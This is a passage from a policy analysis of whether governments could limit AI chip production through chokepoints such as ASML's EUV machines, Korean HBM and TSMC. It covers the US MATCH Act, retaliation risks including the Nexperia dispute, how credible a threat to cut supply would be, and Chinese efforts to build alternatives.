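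The next dispute was about DUV machines. The US government argued that Chinese chipmakers could make advanced chips by combining them with other companies' tools. Van der Lugt points out that many of those tools were American etching machines. American companies had been free to sell these to China while ASML lost its EUV sales there. The US controls announced in October 2022 also left out etching machines until Dutch companies complained.

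In June 2023 the Dutch government agreed to require licenses for ASML's most advanced immersion DUV machines. Van der Lugt writes that the United States had even made its support for Ukraine part of the negotiations, but the article gives no source for this. Four months later Washington restricted older immersion machines that the Dutch had chosen to leave alone, by applying its export rules to any that contained American parts. The Dutch took over licensing for those machines in September 2024 but did not regain the choice of whether to restrict them.

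This record is encouraging for anyone who wants the United States to lead a production limit. The Dutch adopted their own controls less than a year after the American controls of October 2022. But in those cases the government was giving up sales only to China, which brought in about a third of ASML's revenue at the time, and the company could sell the machines elsewhere. A limit on EUV machines would cover TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel, which together are nearly all the buyers.

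### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties in Congress want to write this kind of pressure into law. They introduced the MATCH Act in the House on April 2, 2026 and in the Senate on April 13. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* describes the bill's purpose as stopping adversaries from buying chokepoint equipment that they can't build themselves.

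The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), the version introduced in April, would work in stages:

- Within 60 days, American agencies would list the equipment that China and other "countries of concern" can't make in volume at a comparable standard. The list would have to include every immersion DUV machine, as well as the tools that make the vertical connections in HBM.
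- Diplomats would ask allies that make such equipment to ban its sale to those countries, and to ban the sale and servicing of anything at their advanced chip factories.
- After 150 days, the agencies would either certify that the allies had done so or impose American controls on the allies' exports. They could postpone this once, by up to 90 days.
- The law would expire after five years.

To make the threat credible, the bill claims authority over almost any modern machine. It covers any foreign product that has controlled American content or contains a chip presumed to be made with American technology. The agencies could also restrict how allies use essential American components, including the San Diego light source. Servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

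Lawmakers softened some of this during the year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), filed in June for the annual defense bill, gave allies 240 days and replaced the ban on servicing with a license requirement. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* attributes earlier cuts to objections from allies and American technology companies. Allies evidently have some influence in Washington, although the version Reuters saw kept a countrywide restriction on immersion DUV machines.

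The MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until November, when a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China strengthened its supporters. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding it and two other bills on chip sales to the defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. By that account, allies' deadline is back to 150 days, and ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act will probably become law, but as of December 5 it hadn't. If the president signed it in December, allies would have until May 2027.

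ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

The Dutch government objects to the US bill mainly on principle. A foreign ministry spokesperson argues that each country should set its own export rules and calls extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on November 26 that the bill goes "way too far". He will ask Washington not to enforce it if it passes (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, argued that the bill was unnecessary because Europe's own controls were effective and there was "no leakage", according to Euronews.

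Sjoerdsma's request has some chance of success. Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly it applies the law, and President Trump has tried to stay on good terms with Xi Jinping. ChinaTalk thinks the law would bind future presidents almost permanently, but also that the administration could find some leeway. "Almost permanently" is too strong, because the April and June texts include a five-year expiry date.

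The MATCH Act wouldn't authorize a production limit. It applies only to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and other countries already under American arms restrictions, and it exempts factories that foreign companies already run in China. ASML could still sell TSMC as many machines as it liked. A Congress that wanted a worldwide limit could use the act as a template, keeping most of its provisions and changing the list of countries.

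### Whether Europe can use its leverage

Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describe Europe's position as sovereignty through indispensability. If the United States needs Dutch cooperation to keep lithography machines out of China, Europe can ask for something in return. The proposals for the EU to force an AI pause through ASML rest on the same idea.

Wim Casteels, a researcher in Antwerp, replies in Tech Policy Press that this reasoning treats Europe and the Netherlands as the same. Export licensing is a national power, and Washington prefers to deal with one capital at a time. He also argues that the two sides don't depend on each other equally. ASML's customers are in Asia and the United States, critical parts come from San Diego, and Washington can use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which The Hague cannot match. He points to the American restrictions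 on Anthropic's models in June, which cut Europeans off for nearly three weeks.

Several European writers accept much of this and conclude that the EU should take over export control decisions. The Centre for European Reform's *Can the EU hold back the great tech decoupling?* (2024) notes that Washington was also pressing Germany to restrict ASML's suppliers, including Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf, and argues that joint decisions would make it harder to pressure a single country. Van der Lugt argues that export control was a national matter while the Dutch were deciding for themselves, but became a trade dispute, and so an EU matter, when Washington overruled them in October 2023. Van der Lugt concludes that the EU could then use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 law for responding to economic pressure from other countries.

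That law is the closest thing the EU has to its own power over ASML's exports, because it allows export restrictions. But the EU may use it only against a country that is trying to coerce it, and a large majority of governments would have to agree. It might suit a plan to trade lithography machines for access to American AI, but not a permanent limit meant to make AI safer for everyone.

European governments have had mixed results when they resisted American orders to their companies. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. ChinaTalk recounts that European governments told the companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large companies such as Total left Iran anyway. European governments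 seem to do best when companies can obey them without serious losses, and ASML would find it hard to do without its San Diego operations.

Casteels's legal argument holds for controls on China, where Washington wants ASML to sell less. It is much weaker for a European ban meant to enforce a pause, because Washington would then want ASML to keep selling. American export law can block the delivery of a machine, but it can't force ASML to deliver one. If the United States responded to a Dutch ban by cutting off ASML's supply of light sources, it would make the ban more effective. Washington would have to apply pressure through tariffs, sanctions or military support, and the result would depend on how much pressure each side can bear rather than on who has jurisdiction.

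### A limit with or against the United States

The country with the longest legal reach also hosts most of the world's AI compute, so it would lose the most from a limit.

If the United States led, most of the legal problems would be manageable. Washington could restrict equipment and chips worldwide under existing export law, and it could threaten reluctant allies with the Foreign Direct Product Rule. The Netherlands and Japan have given way to that threat before. Limiting American buyers would be harder. Export controls alone would leave American companies free to buy whatever foreign buyers couldn't, so the United States might end up with an even larger share of compute and AI might hardly slow down. Before restricting their own companies, allies would have good reason to demand that Congress limit American buyers.

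Other governments could legally limit chip production against American wishes for a while. Under their own laws and without anyone else's approval, the Dutch government could refuse licenses for EUV machines bound for Taiwan and South Korea, Taiwan could refuse permits for AI chips, and South Korea could refuse them for HBM. But the United States could help its companies work around the limit. It might use the Defense Production Act to direct parts and engineers at ASML's American sites toward chipmakers in the United States, and it could pay for new factories, but it couldn't quickly replace Zeiss's mirrors or TSMC's Taiwanese plants.

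The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea can each block part of the chip supply chain, which gives them more power over AI than most countries have. But that power lasts only as long as their governments are willing to keep using it, and all three rely on the United States for their defense.

### Whether ASML could move

If the Dutch government imposed a limit that ASML's owners and the United States both opposed, the company might try to leave. Moving its legal headquarters would be fairly easy, and Unilever and Shell both gave up their Dutch legal bases for Britain between 2020 and 2022. But moving only the headquarters would be nearly useless, because export licenses apply to goods leaving a country, whoever owns the company that makes them. To escape the limit, ASML would have to move its factories.

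Leaving the Netherlands would be very slow for ASML, because it would have to move thousands of engineers and many of its parts suppliers are close to Eindhoven. Its mirrors would still come from Zeiss in Germany, so the German government could keep restricting them after ASML had left.

The Dutch government could slow the move further. Sending technical drawings or software for listed machines abroad counts as exporting them, so ASML would need permission to send them to most countries. The general EU license would make transfers to the United States easier unless the government found grounds to restrict them. A law in force since 2023 also lets the government block foreign takeovers of companies with sensitive technology, which would cover an American attempt to buy ASML.

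ASML would be more likely to expand abroad than to leave the Netherlands. It already has large sites in San Diego and Connecticut, and it could put more of its future growth there. When ASML hinted in 2024 that it might grow elsewhere, partly because of proposed limits on foreign workers and students, the Dutch government promised €2.5 billion for housing, transport and training around Eindhoven. The risk of losing ASML's growth could make a Dutch government reluctant to order a limit, even though the company couldn't move its factories in time to escape one.

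## Costs, retaliation and bargaining

A limit on chip production would cost the countries that imposed it tens of billions of dollars a year in lost sales, and the United States or China could add to those losses by retaliating. Some supporters hope that threatening a limit could win an agreement to slow AI. For that to work, other countries would have to believe that the government making the threat would accept the losses and would lift the limit once they complied.

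### What the suppliers would lose

The table gives rough figures for three limits that a single government could order.

| Limit | Sales lost per year | What the sellers could recover |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch ban on EUV machine sales | About €17 billion in 2027 | Income from servicing and upgrading old machines would continue |
| South Korean ban on HBM | About $65 billion at the late-2026 rate | Much of it, by making ordinary DRAM |
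| Taiwanese refusal of AI orders | About $50 billion in 2027 | Some, by selling the wafers to makers of phones, PCs and servers |

The Dutch figure is based on the assumption that ASML would have sold 85 machines at €200 million each. The South Korean figure comes from multiplying Bernstein's third-quarter estimates for Samsung and SK Hynix by four. The Taiwanese figure is based on the assumption that TSMC's AI revenue grows by 50% a year from $22 billion in 2025.

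Without EUV sales, ASML would lose more than a quarter of its current revenue. It has more than 40,000 employees, so cutting staff in proportion would eliminate over 10,000 jobs, and its suppliers would cut jobs too. A government that planned to lift the limit one day might have to pay ASML to keep its engineers. Replacing all €17 billion would cost about 1.4% of Dutch economic output, but only about 0.1% of the EU's. The cost would be manageable if the whole EU shared it, but no government has offered to do so.

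Samsung and SK Hynix could make up much of the loss with ordinary DRAM, so their bigger problem would be their planned factories. 樊 reports that the two plan chip clusters in South Korea costing more than $500 billion in total, and that some analysts already worry about oversupply if the new capacity opens faster than demand grows. Taiwan would lose sales at TSMC and also at Foxconn, Wistron and Quanta, which would have far fewer AI servers to assemble.

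American companies would lose more than any of these suppliers. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology stocks, expects the big technology companies to invest over $1 trillion in 2027 (Oreskovic 2026, *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*). Without new AI chips, the buyers would keep much of that money, but Nvidia and the other chip designers would lose most of their business. A small loss for ASML or SK Hynix can therefore cause a much larger one in the United States, which gives the suppliers leverage and Washington a strong reason to retaliate.

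A ban on HBM or advanced packaging would barely affect buyers of non-AI chips, but a ban on servicing EUV machines would raise the prices they pay, including in the country that imposed the ban.

### The market falls of September and November 2026

On Monday, September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development, investors sold chip stocks around the world. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 large chip companies, fell almost 6%. 樊 cites a preliminary count in which makers of chips and AI hardware lost more than $500 billion in market value. Nvidia lost $176.6 billion, and ASML's American shares fell 7.25%, according to 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). The Nasdaq index fell only 0.56%.

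Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which are among the largest chip buyers, rose by 1.4% to 2% that morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, explained to Roytburg that if AI progress slowed, cloud companies could stop building data centers and collect the profits from those they had. A production limit would probably divide the industry in a similar way, since owners of existing chips could also charge more to rent them out. Chip companies might therefore fight a limit harder than some of their biggest customers.

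The fall doesn't measure what a production limit would cost, because no company had stopped training models and nobody in the debate had proposed making fewer chips. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, and Liu (2026) reports in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* that people in the chip industry expected demand to keep rising. Investors also had other reasons to sell. Oil had risen above $108 a barrel that morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

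Chip stocks also move this much for ordinary reasons. The same index fell 12% in two days around the start of July as investors moved from AI chips to software (Constantin 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*). In late August, Nvidia gained $441.5 billion in market value in a single day after forecasting strong growth. The September losses didn't last long. AMD, which fell 4.4% on the Monday, passed $1 trillion in market value a week later during a rally in chip stocks (Ruberry 2026, *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally*).

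Even without these complications, a share price reflects both how likely investors think a loss is and how large they expect it to be, and the price alone can't separate the two. If investors expected a full stop in AI chip production to halve the value of chip companies, a 6% fall would mean they thought a stop had become 12 percentage points more likely. If they expected a stop to cut that value by only a fifth, the same fall would mean 30 percentage points.

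A larger fall followed the US midterm elections in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress and voters backed candidates and ballot measures against data centers. On November 5 the semiconductor index closed down 12.25%, according to International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026), and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 4.4%. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that analysts at the bank UBS thought construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data center capacity expected in the United States in 2028. Alphabet and Microsoft, which had risen in September, each fell about 2%. South Korea's main stock index lost more than 6%, an early sign of what American limits on AI could cost the country.

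The November fall is better evidence than the September one, because investors were reacting to restrictions that governments might really impose. But it coincided with worries about debt and about whether AI spending would pay off, and some chip stocks recovered part of their losses the next morning. The restrictions also concerned buildings, which companies can put elsewhere. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said that every large cloud company was considering whether to build outside the United States. A limit on chip production would be harder to escape by moving, since chips would be scarce everywhere.

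### How China could retaliate

A limit that covered only EUV machines would hurt China's rivals more than China, which can't buy them anyway. China would have little reason to retaliate and might even welcome the limit. It would react very differently to a limit on DUV machines, servicing or memory. In the third quarter of 2025, China accounted for 42% of ASML's system sales, and more than 90% of its orders were for DUV machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*.

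China's main way to retaliate is to restrict mineral exports. It produces about 98% of the world's gallium, which goes into power and radio chips, and more than half of its germanium, which goes into optical fiber and infrared lenses. In July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its licensing rules for DUV machines, China announced that exporters of both metals would need licenses. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted HBM, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The direct harm was probably modest, since the US Geological Survey had estimated that a total ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion.

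China can retaliate more strongly with rare earths, a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the powerful magnets in cars, weapons and precision machines. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began to require export licenses for seven of the metals. Within weeks Ford had to stop production at a plant in Chicago because it ran short of magnets.

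The escalation peaked that autumn. At the end of September, the United States introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. China responded on October 9 with much wider controls, which covered five more rare earths and, for the first time, foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material, much as the Foreign Direct Product Rule does for American technology. China also said it would review exports for advanced chipmaking case by case. ASML was an obvious target because lithography machines position wafers with magnetic motors.

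Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on October 30. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls and its ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States.

The truce has survived, but its extensions have become shorter. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, a day before the suspension of the October controls was due to expire, China extended it by only two months, to January 10. The licenses China introduced in April 2025 remain in force. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports a similar extension for gallium and germanium, to January 27. China loses almost nothing by keeping a control suspended and can reinstate it within days, so any government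 planning a limit on chip production that hurt China would have to expect a quick response.

### The Nexperia dispute

The Netherlands learned in 2025 how fast such a response can come. Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its wafer factories are in Germany and Britain, but before the dispute about 70% of its shipments came from an assembly plant in Dongguan, southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

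On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act because of concerns that Nexperia's chief executive was improperly moving money, technology and production abroad. A day earlier, the Affiliates Rule had brought Nexperia under American export restrictions because of its owner. In a separate case brought by the company's own board members, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and put almost all the shares under a trustee.

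On October 4, China stopped Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting finished chips. The Dutch order hadn't affected normal production, but within weeks of the export ban carmakers on three continents were short of chips. Honda closed the Mexican factory that makes its HR-V. It estimated the damage from chip shortages at 150 billion yen (about $1 billion) and cut its forecast of annual operating profit from 700 billion yen to 550 billion, according to Jiji Press' *Honda Lowers Full-Year Profit Forecast* (2025). The German supplier Bosch reduced working hours at three plants, including its site in Braga, Portugal, where the cuts affected about 2,500 of 3,300 employees (Tarantas News, *Nexperia chip dispute forces Bosch to scale back EU production*).

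China agreed to resume the exports as part of its truce with the United States, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended the order, which had lasted seven weeks. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called the suspension a constructive step in response to Chinese goodwill. The Netherlands hadn't been able to end the shortage itself and had depended on talks between the United States and China.

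The dispute continued after the minister's measures ended, and the court's measures stayed in place. Nexperia has split into two systems. The Dutch side stopped supplying wafers to Dongguan and is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, while the Chinese side found Chinese wafers. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that on November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech not to interfere, with fines that Wingtech says could reach €300 million. Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China, where a court froze about 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of Nexperia's assets in August.

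The Nexperia dispute shows the risk the Netherlands would take by using ASML against a major power alone. The Dutch order applied to one company, whose chips often cost a few cents each, but China's response forced factories to close in countries that had no part in the dispute. The comparison is limited, because China could retaliate so easily only with most of Nexperia's finished chips coming from a plant in China, whereas ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands. The case also suggests that a measure is easier to keep in place when ministers can't bargain it away. China could press the Dutch government to suspend its own order, but the government couldn't suspend the one issued by a court.

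### How the United States could retaliate

If the Netherlands imposed a limit against American wishes, the United States would probably start with tariffs. These could cover Dutch exports unrelated to ASML, such as flowers, medicines and other machinery. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands, with tariffs because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. He dropped the threat within a week, after European governments had discussed retaliating together and stock markets had fallen. The Dutch would have a better chance of resisting if the rest of the EU backed them, but other EU countries would have to accept the same tariffs for a policy that many of them don't support.

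The United States could apply more serious pressure by threatening to withdraw its security guarantees. The Netherlands depends on American forces through NATO, and South Korea hosts about 28,500 American troops. In March 2025 Washington stopped sending military aid to Ukraine and sharing intelligence with it for about a week, and Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal. The United States might not go that far with a NATO member over lithography machines, but it wouldn't have to, because European governments are already unsure whether it would defend them and would be careful not to give it another grievance.

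Withholding EUV light sources would only reinforce a Dutch ban, so the United States might instead withhold the lasers that ASML's San Diego division also makes for the company's DUV machines. That would threaten ASML's remaining business, but it would also deprive Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plants of machines they need.

### Why Taiwan is different

Taiwan has more to lose than the Netherlands or South Korea, because China claims its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwan buys nearly all its imported weapons from the United States, and no formal treaty obliges Washington to defend it. It also imports almost all its energy and stores only enough liquefied natural gas for about 11 days, so a blockade could stop TSMC's factories without an attack on them.

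Many Taiwanese regard the chip industry as a "silicon shield" that gives other countries a reason to protect the island. Refusing American orders for AI chips would weaken that shield. The United States would still need Taiwan's chips for phones, servers and military equipment, but an American president who considers AI essential to staying ahead of China might see a refusal as a betrayal, especially since Chinese chipmakers could keep making AI chips.

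The US government already wants to depend less on Taiwan for chips. In September 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed that the United States make half of the chips it needs, and in January 2026 Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in the United States as part of a deal that lowered tariffs. If Taiwan limited chip production, it would strengthen the case for moving the remaining production elsewhere.

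Joining a US-led limit would be much safer for Taiwan. It could ask for something in return, such as faster weapons deliveries or a clearer promise of defense. It would still worry about the future, because the United States would have less reason to keep its promise if it needed fewer Taiwanese chips.

### When a threat to cut supply is credible

A threat is credible if, when the time comes to carry it out, the government making it would gain more from doing so than it would lose in sales and retaliation. The target must also expect compliance to end the harm, because otherwise it has no reason to give in. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, pointed out that a threat to punish someone for an action has to include a promise not to punish them if they refrain.

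The two conditions conflict in the case of AI. A government that believed AI could kill everyone would gain much from limiting chips, whatever other countries did, so its threat would be credible. But other countries would doubt that it would ever lift the limit. To convince them, it would need to ask for something it valued more than the limit, such as a ban on large training runs that inspectors could verify.

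A Dutch ban on selling EUV machines would cost ASML billions at once, while AI chip output would probably keep growing for a year or more, so a Dutch government would bear most of the losses before it saw any effect. A ban on servicing would work faster, but it would also raise chip prices for European buyers, and judging by the Nexperia order, a Dutch government may tolerate little of that. Boekestijn's plan is to withhold machines until Europe gets access to American AI. Compliance would clearly end that ban, but the Netherlands would gain nothing from carrying it out, so Washington could wait.

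The Dutch could make a threat more believable by giving up some of their freedom to back down. They could agree with other EU countries to share the cost before making the threat, or pass a law under which the ban would start automatically on a set date.

American threats to allies have been much more credible, because using the Foreign Direct Product Rule against an ally's company does the United States little harm and the threat ends when the ally complies. The December 2024 rules on chipmaking equipment exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had adopted similar controls, but not South Korea. The MATCH Act would work the same way.

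A US-led limit on the world's chip supply would be a less credible threat, since American companies would bear most of the cost. China would have good reason to doubt it coming from a president who says the United States must stay ahead. An offer to stop US chip purchases once China accepted inspections would be more convincing, because China could watch TSMC's AI lines close and know that Washington had given something up. But China would also have to limit its own chipmakers and believe that a later president wouldn't reverse the deal.

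Taiwan could hardly make a credible threat against the United States, because it would be risking its own defense. In 2021 two academics proposed in a US Army journal that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's factories if China attacked. That threat would be more credible, because Taiwan would lose much less by destroying factories it was about to lose anyway. If it stopped making AI chips in peacetime, it would give up business it could otherwise keep.

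### Whether chip controls help or hurt a negotiated pause

People who want a mutual pause disagree about the American chip export controls on China. One advocate who works on export control policy argues that the controls make a pause possible, because China would agree to stop only if the alternative were a race it was losing. If the United States first gave China equal access to chips, China would be well placed to race and would have no reason to stop. The advocate compares this to arms control, where countries disarm as part of a treaty rather than before it, and adds that the diplomatic damage from the controls is already done and easing them wouldn't restore China's trust.

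An opponent replies that using the chip controls as leverage would make sense if the United States were seeking a pause, but no administration has sought one. The Biden administration imposed the controls to stay ahead, and the Trump administration is even less interested in stopping. A deal needs trust as well as leverage, and the United States already has plenty of leverage, so adding more in a way that reduces trust makes a deal less likely. The opponent also thinks AI chips are closer to oil than to fighter jets, because they have so many civilian uses, and countries usually treat an oil embargo as a hostile act. Lifting the controls would restore some of the lost trust, just as stock prices partly recovered in 2025 when Trump withdrew some of his tariffs.

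Talks between the United States and China give some support to both sides of the argument. In November 2023, about a year after the first broad controls, Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American restrictions, and the Biden administration never held a second round. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control, blaming American weapons sales to Taiwan. Biden and Xi still agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. So the controls didn't make agreement impossible, but the agreement was narrow and asked neither country to give up computing power.

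The 2025 truce is the best evidence that export controls can win concessions, and it counts against the claim that easing them gains nothing. China wanted relief from the Affiliates Rule enough to suspend its rare earth controls in return. But China was using leverage of its own, and the two governments traded access to goods. When Washington let Nvidia resume selling one of its weaker AI chips to China in July 2025, Lutnick described the decision as part of a deal on magnets. The United States has been using its chip leverage to get minerals, and it can't use the same leverage again to get a pause.

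It is also unclear how much Beijing values relief. After those sales resumed, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chips, partly to support domestic suppliers. The scale of smuggling suggests that Chinese companies badly want Nvidia's best chips. But Xi's government would be the one negotiating a pause, and it may care more about self-sufficiency.

This record does not test the advocate's main claim, because no American government has told China that the controls would end if both countries paused. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026), but no meeting is known to have produced a limit on AI development. The opponent is right that China has little reason to see the controls as an invitation to pause. That is partly a fault in how Washington has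 used them, and a future government could correct it by stating its terms.

In 1979, NATO announced that it would put new American missiles in Western Europe and offered in the same decision to negotiate limits on them. When the first missiles arrived in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They came back in 1985, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 eliminated the missiles on both sides. The leverage probably helped, but only after it had stopped the talks for more than a year. The Soviet Union had also known from the start what terms would get the missiles removed.

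## How long the leverage would last

Control over chip production would probably remain useful for one to ten years, depending on which step governments restricted and whether China took part. Chinese factories already make AI chips without EUV machines, and chipmakers elsewhere are building alternatives to TSMC. A limit would weaken even if nobody built a rival factory, because developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability. They already own millions of chips, and no government knows where all of them are.

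### Chinese processors made without EUV

SMIC, China's largest foundry, prints Huawei's processors with DUV machines, using several passes for the finest layers. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should raise that density by only about 20%. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade, because it can't buy EUV machines.

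Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC also gets substantially fewer working dies from a 7 nm-class wafer than TSMC does. An industry report reposted on the chip forum SemiWiki forecast a yield of about 30% for SMIC's 5 nm process. The forecast is weak evidence because it predates full production.

Huawei has changed its designs to cope with low yields. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two dies of about 665 mm² each. The Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, has two dies of about 400 mm² each. If defects land at random, the share of good dies falls exponentially as dies get larger, so a process that yields 30% good dies at 400 mm² would yield about 14% at 665 mm². A wafer has room for about 140 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger, so it would produce about 21 complete chips with the new design and five with the old.

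At 21 chips per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 5 million Ascend 950s a year, more than three times Huawei's expected output of AI chips in 2026. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, figures they call conservative. Huawei's AI chips share that capacity with phone processors, and Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, wants enough of it for half a million AI chips in 2026. Even so, China appears to have enough processor capacity for several million AI chips a year.

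SMIC's longer-term goals are much less certain. It reportedly wants to make 100,000 wafers a month with its 7 nm and 5 nm processes within about two years, and 500,000 a month by 2030. The 2030 goal would mean 6 million wafers a year, while the world's foundries together made fewer than 4 million leading-edge wafers in 2025. SMIC would need far more immersion DUV machines to reach that goal, and China still buys nearly all of its lithography machines from ASML.

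### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

China's AI chip makers are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is why the American HBM controls of December 2024 hurt Huawei. CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, is trying to close the gap. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT devoted 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and will devote 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. CXMT's HBM is about two generations behind the best. XMC, a smaller Chinese company, might add a tenth as much capacity as CXMT.

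If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia that year. Output could then grow quickly. In an optimistic scenario, Chinese companies would start 2 million DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If China's HBM capacity instead grew tenfold between 2026 and 2030, which is closer to what analysts expect of CXMT, Huawei could make about 7 to 10 million by the same calculation.

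Epoch AI concludes that Huawei won't catch up with Nvidia this decade. That comparison suits export controls aimed at China, but a worldwide limit would stop or freeze Nvidia's output too. The importance of China's new chips would then depend on how much they added to the stock of chips already installed.

Suppose all production outside China stopped at the end of 2026, when the world will have about 50 million H100-equivalents. If these were distributed like past deliveries, about 36 million would be in the United States and 5 million in China. China would overtake the United States in AI compute in about 2031 on Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, or in about 2033 on the slower path. Other Chinese chip designers could make this happen sooner, while Huawei's immature software could delay the benefit of the extra chips.

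A limit that excluded China would therefore probably end for political reasons long before China had matched TSMC or SK Hynix. An American government is unlikely to wait until 2031 to see whether the forecast was right. If China joined, inspectors would have to monitor SMIC and CXMT as well as their foreign rivals.

### A Chinese EUV machine

China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* recounts a Reuters report from December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in early 2025 and was testing it in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype hadn't made any working chips. The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but most industry experts thought that was unrealistic and that a fully functional machine could take a decade. They conceded that China was progressing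 faster than they had expected.

A prototype is years away from volume production. The machine has to print many layers that line up within a few nanometers, and do so thousands of times a day without breaking down. The builders also need suppliers who can make the mirrors and light sources repeatedly. ASML delivered its first demonstration EUV machines to research centers in 2006 and its first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018. If China took the same 12 years from early 2025, it would reach high-volume manufacturing in 2037. It will probably be faster, because its engineers know that the method works and some of them helped develop it at ASML.

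China could undermine a production limit with far fewer machines than ASML has sold. One ASML machine could print the processors for about 2 million flagship AI chips a year if everything went well. If a Chinese machine worked at a tenth of that rate, ten of them could print as many. Machines that slow would be unprofitable for a phone chipmaker, but a government that badly wanted AI chips might pay for them.

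Chinese companies are also working on immersion DUV machines, which are easier to build. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one made by Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai startup. If it works in volume production, China could keep making 7 nm chips after losing access to ASML's machines and service. Restrictions on DUV equipment, such as those in the MATCH Act, might then be effective for only a few years.

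### The alleged leak of an EUV machine

In June 2026 American officials alleged that China might already have an EUV machine from ASML. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had raised the concern with senior ASML executives in a series of meetings, according to a Bloomberg report described in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine to China and called the rumors "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation" (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*).

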